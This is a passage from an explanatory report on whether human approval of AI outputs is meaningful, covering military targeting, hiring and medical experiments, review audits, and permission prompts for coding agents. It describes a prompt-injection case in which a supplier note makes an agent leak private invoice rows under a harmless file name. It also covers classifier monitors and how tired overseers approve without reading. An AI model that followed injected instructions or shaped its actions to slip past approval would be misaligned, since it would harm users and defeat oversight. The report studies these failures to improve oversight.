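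The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding does not establish whether the approving officer personally broke the law, or who among the planners, database staff and commanders knew what. An officer who sees a record labeled "Revolutionary Guard", with no visible warning, may reasonably believe the label, but one who dismisses a warning to save time has a much weaker defense.

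### Findings that nobody has published

The Pentagon's own inquiry could settle much of this. According to KEYT, an American television station, the Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school. Cooper has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

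The report would be most useful if it showed what the approving officer saw on the screen, how long the file was open and how many other proposals the officer rejected that day. Without those details, Minab shows that human approval failed to stop one terrible error, but not that the approval was nominal. Careful reviewers also miss some errors, and nobody outside the military knows how many wrong targets officers removed.

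### Why there is an officer at all

Even an army with no legal duties towards civilians would want an officer to approve strikes, rather than let software fire at whatever it proposed. Commanders need to decide what to hit first, save expensive missiles for important targets, keep their own troops out of the way and avoid bringing another country into the war. By the two-question test, the officer's job as a whole is therefore probably not nominal, unlike a robo-signer's, which existed only because courts demanded affidavits.

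An army has less reason of its own to check for civilians than to carry out the rest of the review. When an officer mistakes a school for a barracks, the attacker loses a missile and some reputation, while the children's families bear nearly all of the harm. The law therefore makes the most difference to this check, which a hurried organisation would probably cut first.

The evidence fits this expectation but is far from proving it. According to the sources on Lavender, officers kept a check that took seconds but did not read the intelligence. In the United States, a strategy launched in 2022 called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the Trump administration ended that programme in 2025. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people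 to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). The commanders who approve strikes kept their positions. These cuts followed a change of political priorities, so they should not be attributed to the software alone.

Another reason to keep a person in the process is public legitimacy. After Minab, Pentagon officials stressed that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders decide. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, though this was his own assessment, not a finding. Such statements reassure people who fear killer robots, but none, as reported in the press, describes what the human checked. An officer used this way fits Crootof and colleagues' stand-in role well, even if the same officer also does valuable work.

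### Someone to blame, or judgment made earlier

Some critics think the officer is mainly there to take the blame, as a "moral crumple zone" between the public and the people who bought the software. The officials who blamed human error in March gave this view some support, since that explanation protects the technology. But an officer can take the blame publicly only if the public knows who the officer is. Jeffrey Stephan's name was on every affidavit he signed for GMAC, whereas the public does not know who approved the strike on the school, and no officer appears to have taken the blame for it in public. So far, officials have protected the system by blaming an unnamed person, without holding anyone responsible. That might change when the inquiry comes out, particularly if it blames junior staff for ignoring the alerts and passes over whoever set the pace.

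Defenders of current practice reply that people exercise the important judgment before the final approval. Before a war, commanders and their lawyers decide which kinds of target are lawful, which places to spare, how much civilian harm an attack may risk and whose permission it needs. Analysts study individual sites. An officer who spends a minute on a target may be applying months of work by other people, and the US directive's broad idea of human judgment allows for this. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office takes a stricter view of employers' early design choices.

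The defence is good for an army that does the earlier work properly, but it gives less support to the practices described in Gaza and Minab. According to the sources, the earlier judgment about Lavender was that one wrong name in ten was acceptable, which is a decision about the list and not about any person on it. At Minab, somebody had apparently judged the site correctly years before, but that judgment was out of date. Allam also reports that the administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and widened the categories of target, so officers were applying looser rules than before.

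When judgment moves to an earlier stage, the final officer is responsible for checking whether that judgment still holds. This takes less time than investigating a target from the beginning, but the officer needs a recent image, the date of the last review and permission to delay a strike.

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the system, which can now flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also review and update planned targets more thoroughly before anyone authorises a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. More flags may help an officer who has time to follow them up, but CNN's sources described people who went ahead despite warnings.

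There is little evidence yet about whether AI-assisted targeting harms fewer civilians overall. The US government argued in 2018 that automated identification and tracking can make attacks more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties (Airwars, 2026), studied early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm, and reports that harm increased after the technology was introduced. Other aspects of the war may also have changed, so the increase does not prove that the software was responsible.

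Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing tasks. He worries less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. An army could learn how often its approving officers were wrong by investigating a random sample of its strikes, including those nobody had complained about, though this would take more than one person.

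## Experiments on whether reviewers catch machine errors

Outsiders don't know how many wrong outputs reviewers at Cigna, SCHUFA's client banks or the US military have stopped, because nobody has published a list of the wrong outputs. In an experiment, the researchers usually know which outputs are wrong and can count how many each participant catches. They can also change how the review works, so experiments are the best evidence on whether better design can make nominal review useful.

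### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment in 2023. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had done well.

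One group of 460 worked without AI. A second group of 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third group of 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AI systems equally often. Without AI, they tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. They preferred men when using the generic AI, which also led them to discriminate against Italians. The warning did not prevent any of these effects.

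Rubber-stamping was not the cause either. Participants picked the AI's clear favourite only about 55 percent of the time, barely more often than chance, although most would have earned more by always following it. A regulator who looked only at the override rate would have concluded that these reviewers were exercising independent judgment. They changed many outcomes, so their involvement was not nominal, but they left in place the ones that a ban on discrimination requires someone to change.

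The experiment paid people for picking good performers, not for fairness, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two (about 91 percent against 85 percent in hiring), so the pay partly explains why people followed it. But incentives at work are often similar. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said that in their jobs they put the company's interests first when those conflicted with their own view of fairness.

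Participants in a University of Washington experiment were more compliant. They chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices followed the AI's bias.

### Clinicians who see a wrong diagnosis

In a 2023 experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked MRI scans for torn knee ligaments. Each read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. Their accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it. They made 290 mistakes when using the AI. In 132 of these (45.5 percent), the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those 132 mistakes to automation bias.

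The 45.5 percent figure makes the AI look more harmful than it was, because it is a share of only the mistakes that remained after the AI had helped to remove most of the others. Without the AI, the clinicians had made about 1,000 mistakes. The AI corrected 833 wrong diagnoses, about six for every correct diagnosis it turned wrong. A better AI that prevented more of the mistakes clinicians make on their own could push the share towards 100 percent without misleading them more often.

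The scans that the AI got wrong matter most for human oversight. The published breakdown implies there were about 18. Clinicians diagnosed 77 percent of these correctly when they worked alone and 67 percent when they saw the AI's wrong answer. Seeing it made them less accurate, but they still caught two thirds of the AI's errors. They averaged 9.4 seconds per scan, about as long as Cigna's busiest doctor could have spent on a claim, but they had the scan and the patient's history in front of them.

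Radiologists did far worse in a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven of them rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Reviewers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
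|---|---|---|
| Knee clinicians | 99% | 67% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81% | 25% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |

The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why their results differ. The knee clinicians saw how confident the AI was and had been told not to rely on it completely, while the radiologists had just watched it succeed ten times in a row. Rating a mammogram on a scale may also leave more room for doubt than deciding whether a ligament is torn.

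In interviews, all the knee clinicians the researchers asked denied that the AI had misled them. A bank employee or an officer who sincerely testifies that they used independent judgment may be equally mistaken.

### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

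On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Together they beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the AI's results worse (g = −0.54).

In two tasks from a single experiment, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. People identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. But they spotted fake hotel reviews only 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. They must have rejected more of its correct answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI.

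The pattern holds on average, but the knee experiment is an exception. The AI was right on about 91 percent of scans, slightly better than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone.

These results suggest that a required reviewer is least likely to improve decisions on tasks at which organisations expect software to do well. This matters for attribution rules because those are mostly the tasks that organisations automate.

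### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One remedy is to interrupt quick acceptance of the AI's answer, for example by making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that they reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than explanations did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reported that participants tended to find the most effective versions frustrating. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three cognitive forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

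In a stricter version, people never see the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice.

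That gain came entirely from cases the AI got right. In cases it got wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. Arithmetic explains most of this. Suppose each person is right 75 percent of the time. If the AI is right, only one of the two people has to agree with it, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.25², or 94 percent. If the AI is wrong, both people have to be right, and the chance of that is 0.75², or 56 percent, compared with 75 percent for a single person who ignored the AI.

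The AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. A hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses could reasonably adopt the procedure, but it is poorly suited to a law that requires a person specifically to catch the machine's errors.

It also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to judge every case from the beginning, and between 22 and 49 percent of cases needed a second person. An employer that bought software to avoid reading 400 applications would still have to read all of them, and a second person would have to review some.

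### Explanations and written reasons

Showing reviewers why the AI reached its answer is probably the most popular remedy, but its results are disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. In an American trial, systematically biased AI made hospital clinicians less accurate, and highlighting the parts of the image that the AI had used did not help (*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, JAMA, 2023). In a set of five experiments with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from the beginning.

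In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of explanation. They asked 48 people with no relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. Some decisions came with an AI recommendation and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias with both than when they decided alone. Adding the chart to the recommendation improved fairness only marginally, so much of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The charts showed randomly generated levels of bias, so the experiment could not test whether people detect real bias.

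Organisations can also ask reviewers to explain their decisions. Many want a written reason only when a reviewer disagrees with the software, which makes agreeing quicker. If a note takes two minutes and a click takes two seconds, a reviewer with 100 cases and one hour has time for fewer than 30 disagreements, even without reading anything. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend asking for reasons for agreement as well. The logic is sound, but this is advice rather than a test result. The closest experimental support is in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, which reports that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to consider explicitly why the AI might be mistaken.

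Untested advice is common in this field. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* surveyed published reviews and found that they generally present remedies as recommendations or design principles, without comparing how well they work.

### Fewer cases to review

The evidence for reducing reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a study of radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists stopped using the AI's findings because weighing them was too demanding. The paper also cites research on clinical software in which a high volume of alerts made staff accept fewer of them. Overloaded reviewers may therefore ignore the AI's output instead of accepting it, and either way they are no longer comparing it with the evidence.

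*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows more directly how checking time limits detection, using a language model as the reviewer. The model looked for a single wrong figure planted in a financial draft. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. It never missed an error on a line it had checked. Human reviewers also cannot catch errors on lines they have no time to check, and they would presumably do worse than the model because they get tired and misread numbers.

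A manager can reduce the load on reviewers by having the software withhold advice that is likely to mislead them. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42 percent of the misleading cases, lost only 3 percent of the corrections, and reduced total mistakes by about 9 percent. They calculated this from their existing results without rerunning the test. A 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that hiding poor predictions helps when the person is better than the model, but that it is preferable to show every prediction when the model is better.

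### How a planted-error audit works

Organisations can estimate d, the chance that a reviewer notices a wrong output, without a laboratory. They can plant known errors in the normal queue, as Kasneci and Kasneci propose. A company that ranks job applicants could run the audit as follows.

1. Collect past applications that experts agree were strong but that the software ranked low. Genuine software errors are better than invented ones, which may be too easy. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time, so people seem to struggle with many of the cases that defeat the AI.
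2. Disguise these applications and add them to the queue over several weeks, without telling reviewers which they are. Make sure that no planted decision takes effect.
3. Let reviewers mark an output as doubtful without having to reject it. If the audit counts only rejections, it measures d × a, because it misses reviewers who notice an error but dare not act.
4. Divide the number of planted errors that reviewers noticed by the number planted. If they noticed 21 of 60, the estimate of d is 35 percent.
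5. Work out the margin of error. For 21 of 60, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 24 to 48 percent. With 7 of 20 it would run from 18 to 57 percent, too wide to tell a poor reviewer from a fairly good one.
6. Count how often reviewers also marked correct outputs as doubtful.

The last step is necessary because a reviewer who objects to 35 percent of outputs at random will also catch about 35 percent of the planted errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people use AI, corrects for this with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

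sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of errors the reviewer flags, F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer flags, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The random objector has equal H and F, so scores zero. A reviewer who flags 35 percent of errors and 2 percent of correct outputs scores about 1.7. If a reviewer catches none of ten planted errors, z is infinite, so the usual correction adds one half to the number caught and one to the number planted, giving an H of 0.5/11, or about 5 percent.

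The same theory can be used to judge whether a reviewer is suspicious enough. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for every error. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reviewer should therefore object only when what they see is at least 19 times as likely to appear with a wrong output as with a correct one. If a missed error is 19 times as harmful, they should object whenever what they see is more likely to appear with a wrong output. A low override rate can therefore be right when missed errors do little harm, as with film recommendations, but indefensible when they do great harm, as with air strikes.

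If d is 35 percent, reviewers who always acted on their doubts would stop 17 or 18 of the 50 errors in a day's 1,000 outputs. The audit does not measure how many real errors there are, so the company must estimate that number by checking a random sample of ordinary decisions. There seem to be no published results from an audit of this kind on people who review AI decisions at work.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

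Lawmakers have often responded to flawed government software by requiring a human overseer. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this makes matters worse. People cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require, so the requirement does not protect anyone. But it makes the software look safe, which helps agencies adopt systems they should have rejected and blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

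An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose caseworkers decide 10,000 benefit claims a year and get 3 percent, or 300, wrong. The agency replaces them with software that gets 5 percent wrong, an error rate nobody would accept without human oversight. If the overseers stop 30 percent of the 500 errors, 350 remain. The agency has complied with the policy, and 50 more people a year receive a wrong decision. The overseers would have to stop 40 percent of the errors to match the old system.

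Green proposes that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could examine this justification before the agency started using the algorithm.

The experiments support Green's premise only in part. Inexperienced radiologists missed four fifths of the wrong suggestions, and the professionals in the Commission's experiment did not prevent discrimination, but the knee clinicians caught two thirds of the AI's errors. Berg found that review by a separate risk department at a real bank cut mortgage defaults by more than half. In the benefits example, people also outperform the software, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that in such cases the combination usually does better than either alone. Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that it works for some tasks and some designs,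 and that the general claim that people cannot do it is too strong.

But the reply helps an agency only if its overseers work about as carefully as people in experiments. Green's proposal would make the agency check whether they do, which a policy that merely requires an overseer does not. The agency could present evidence such as a planted-error audit from a trial period, and in the example the public could insist on a detection rate well above 40 percent. The likely weakness is that the agency would write its own justification and could plant errors that are easy to spot.

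*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a report by Commission researchers, recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together, instead of relying on individual reviewers. It also recommends giving reviewers guidance on when to override the AI and data on their own performance and biases. The EDPS adds that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and design its oversight accordingly.

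### What participants do not face

In almost all of these experiments, participants faced no penalty for disagreeing with the AI. They did not have to explain overrides to a manager or keep pace with a quota, and no patient or applicant could sue them. The experiments therefore measure the formula's d when a is close to one. A company with the same software and equally capable staff could stop far fewer errors.

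The stakes were also low. HR professionals in the Commission's experiment earned about six euros on average. *Check the box!*, a 2023 hiring experiment, found that people who checked the AI's output more thoroughly made better decisions. Some participants were told that they were responsible for the result, but that puts less pressure on a reviewer than the prospect of losing a licence. Real liability could make reviewers more careful or, as the EDPS warns, more afraid to override, and these experiments do not show which effect is larger.

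Errors were also unusually frequent in some experiments. The AI was wrong on 30 percent of the later mammograms, and people may pay less attention when errors are rare. The participants knew they were in a study, and most sessions were much shorter than a year of processing claims.

HCAMag quotes Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the University of Washington experiment, as saying that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible." Employers already have this data, and a large one could randomly assign its recruiters to different daily quotas, plant the same errors in every queue, and compare how many each group caught and how many it was willing to reject.

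## AI agents: what a person's approval is worth

In most of those experiments, people judged a finished output, such as a diagnosis or a recommended applicant. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, but it asks a person to approve individual steps as it works. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and companies that sell coding agents have published figures on how people respond to these requests.

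### How a permission prompt works

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent reads some files, edits the code, runs the test and tries again if it fails. Before certain steps, the software shows a permission prompt that names a command or a file and lets the programmer allow or refuse the step. Nothing happens until the programmer answers, so each prompt is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. The programmer can usually also tell the software to stop asking about that kind of command.

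By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had to ask permission to do anything except read files, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which Anthropic published in March 2026 to introduce an alternative, explained that every file edit and command triggered a prompt.

A bank employee who reviews a credit score sees one number about one applicant and knows what approval will do. A programmer using an AI agent may see hundreds of approval prompts in a day, and the text of a prompt often doesn't show what approving it will do. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt gave too little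 information to judge.

The harm may also lie in the sequence of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file, named "report.csv", to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the approval request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

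Researchers asked 80 volunteers to allow or deny requests from AI agents, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. Those with a second interface, which added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, approved 32.5 percent. A third interface presented the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. Volunteers using it approved 24.2 percent, although the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the improvement over the second interface. The better prompts also took longer to read, about 33 seconds for the third interface compared with 16 for the conventional one. At 33 seconds each, 500 prompts would take over four and a half hours.

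### What a 97 percent approval rate shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97 percent by August 2026. Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts without reading them.

But a 97 percent approval rate is a 3 percent override rate, which proves little when most of an agent's steps are harmless. If one command in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 percent of commands, more than Claude Code's users approve. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. People evidently read the plans, but they may reject one because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how many dangerous commands they would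 notice.

Anthropic's test with planted commands is much better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent on coding tasks, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether a command may run. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the whole table:

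| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, six more than the classifier alone. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

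Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a programmer about to change a live customer database may read more carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 76.6 percent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. But only 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time.

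People can do better than 13.6 percent in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those asked to approve or block every action blocked about 60 percent of the seven. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, such as a request to read recent bank transactions. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell how much the plain wording helped.

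Many programmers already see few approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62 percent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched prompts off or told the software not to ask again about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In August 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, also has a classifier review actions by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats.

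By the two-question test, these prompts are often close to nominal in effect, but Anthropic introduced them as a precaution, not because a rule required them. It replaced them when it judged that something else worked better. If a statute had required a person's approval for every command, Anthropic could not have done that until the law changed, however little the approval was worth.

### Approving less and interrupting more

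Programmers who stop approving each step an AI agent takes may still be supervising it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

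This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted. It also reports that about a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, the user already had enough help. These figures don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. Supervision can work at least sometimes, since a human reviewer stopped a harmful action by an agent in a 2026 case reported by the UK AI Security Institute.

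People seem to do much of their correcting after the agent has finished a stretch of work. In real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, but objected to its response after about 46 percent of their requests. Correcting code afterward is often good enough, because the programmer can discard a bad edit before anyone else uses it, but objecting to an email is too late once the agent has sent it.

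Step-by-step approval also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87 percent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an alternative in which the agent presents its whole plan first, so that the user can edit and approve it once. People do seem to exercise judgment at that stage. But the agent can still surprise the user after approval. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they had expected.

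### How oversight wears down the overseer

A drop from 17 to 5 percent within one session could be ordinary tiredness, which sleep would cure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires.

Their argument starts from how much current products demand of users. Someone using an agent to get a job done is also supposed to check that it acts safely, which means following plans, commands and explanations that it produces faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. In one cited study, experienced developers assumed that the agent would do what its plan stated and that code which passed its tests was correct.

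Another part of the argument is that people who delegate a task for months get less practice at it, and newcomers may never learn it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983 as an irony of automation: the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.

Developers could then make the problem worse without meaning to, because they often train and evaluate models on whether people approve of the output. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, the next model learns to produce confident summaries that invite quick approval, and the next users check even less. In a related warning, Salerno and colleagues say that tools should not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may just be worn out.

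Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers of AI agents and for employers that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, offer a choice between options at important moments, let users review related changes together, and leave mechanical checks to software. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and drop productivity targets that penalise careful reading. They could also ensure that overseers do not benefit from approving the output. Either group could track how long reviews take or plant known errors to find out whether attention is slipping. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without doing better reviews.

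The paper answers three opposing views. One is that the effects are exaggerated and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

Some people think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Critics partly agree, but object that a tired person may not read an explanation and that no display can fix an employer's unreasonable quota. The results from Hossain and colleagues fit both views fairly well. Better information more than halved unsafe approvals, but people with the best interface still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

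The last opposing view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have made models reliably follow human intentions. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human approval cannot produce it if the people approving are no longer paying attention.

Their account of tiredness is well supported, and Anthropic's test adds to the evidence. The claim that supervision causes a lasting loss of skill has weaker support. Much of the evidence for it concerns other kinds of automation or AI used for other purposes, such as writing essays. Nobody appears to have spent a year following people who supervise agents and measuring whether they got worse at catching errors. The rising interruption rate among experienced users is mild evidence against the claim, though it doesn't measure whether the interruptions were the right ones.

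Anthropic and Cursor have acted on a view somewhat different from the three opposing views, that another model should do most of the approving. Anthropic's test supports this view for clearly dangerous commands. The company also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Bainbridge's irony applies to those reviewers too if they get little practice at reviewing anything else.

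### Contracts that no person reviewed

The law often makes a person or company responsible for software without requiring anyone to approve what it does. In the United States, under the E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2010), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" made it. The act defines an electronic agent as an automated system that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time.

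The protection applies only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The act does not explain what makes an action attributable, as TinyFish notes in a commentary. State law is more specific about review. Under Ohio's version of the uniform state law on electronic transactions, reproduced by Trellis, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms.

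Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent orders 500 printers instead of five. The firm cannot escape the contract merely by showing that no employee looked at the order. It could still argue that the agent's action was not attributable to it, perhaps because a criminal had taken control of the agent, or rely on ordinary defences such as mistake. The contract does not depend on an employee having clicked "approve", although a click would have made attribution easier to prove.

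A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result for bad advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly told him that passengers could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused to pay, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and owed Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline was liable even though no employee had approved the answer. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is simple enough to apply to other companies.

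California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

These rules remove one reason to add a nominal reviewer, because the company is answerable whether or not a person approved the agent's action. A European lender can hope to avoid duties by having a clerk confirm each score, but a company gains no comparable exemption by having an employee confirm each of its agent's purchases. Permission prompts could still shift blame between companies and their customers. If an agent deletes a customer's files, its developer could point out that the customer approved the command, even if the command was "python3 setup.py" and the prompt was the customer's 300th that day. The customer would then be in the moral crumple zone. No court appears to have decided how much legal weight such an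 approval carries.

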